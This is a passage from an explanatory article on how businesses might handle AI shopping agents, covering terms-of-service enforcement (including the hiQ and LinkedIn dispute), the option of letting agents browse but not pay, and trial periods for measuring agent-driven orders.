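The Ninth Circuit said that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. LinkedIn relied on its own terms in an earlier dispute with the data company hiQ. In 2022, hiQ won an appeal over whether hacking law let LinkedIn stop it from copying public profiles, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ's conduct.

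A contract binds only those who agree to it. Amazon's customers accept its conditions when they open an account, but someone who checks out as a guest at the herb shop may never see a ban on agents on a page linked from the footer. A business that wants to enforce a ban should include it in the terms that customers accept at checkout. Those terms may be harder to enforce against OpenAI, because the customer is the buyer.

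Enforcing the ban against the customer can also be unpleasant for both sides. If United cancels a ticket a week before Christmas, the passenger may have to pay far more for another flight. Stopping a dot before it pays is much less trouble, and the signature on its requests makes this easy.

### Middle courses

A business can accept agents for some tasks and refuse them for others. The simplest compromise is to let dots browse but not pay. The dot can find the herb set, check its price and give the customer a link. The customer then buys it on their own phone, so the shop gets another chance to sell the watering can, and the payment comes from a device its fraud checks recognize. But some customers won't bother with the extra step. A shop that chooses this should show a clear message where it stops the dot, such as "Please ask your customer to complete this order", because a dot that meets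 an unexplained error may try another shop.

Letting dots use guest checkout but not customer accounts suits most small retailers better than it suits an airline, whose customers often need to change a booking after they pay.

Some restrictions make sense only for particular products or steps. A ticket seller could block agents for the first hour of a popular sale and admit them afterwards. An airline could let an agent book the flight but require the passenger to complete the safety declaration. United bans "unauthorized" agents, so it could approve particular ones later, and it says it will keep evaluating how agents work with its services.

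A shop that can't decide could admit dots for three months and compare their orders with its customer records. Orders from new email addresses suggest that dots are bringing in new customers, although a regular customer may use a different address. If most of the orders come from existing customers who now buy fewer extras, the shop could go back to only letting dots browse.
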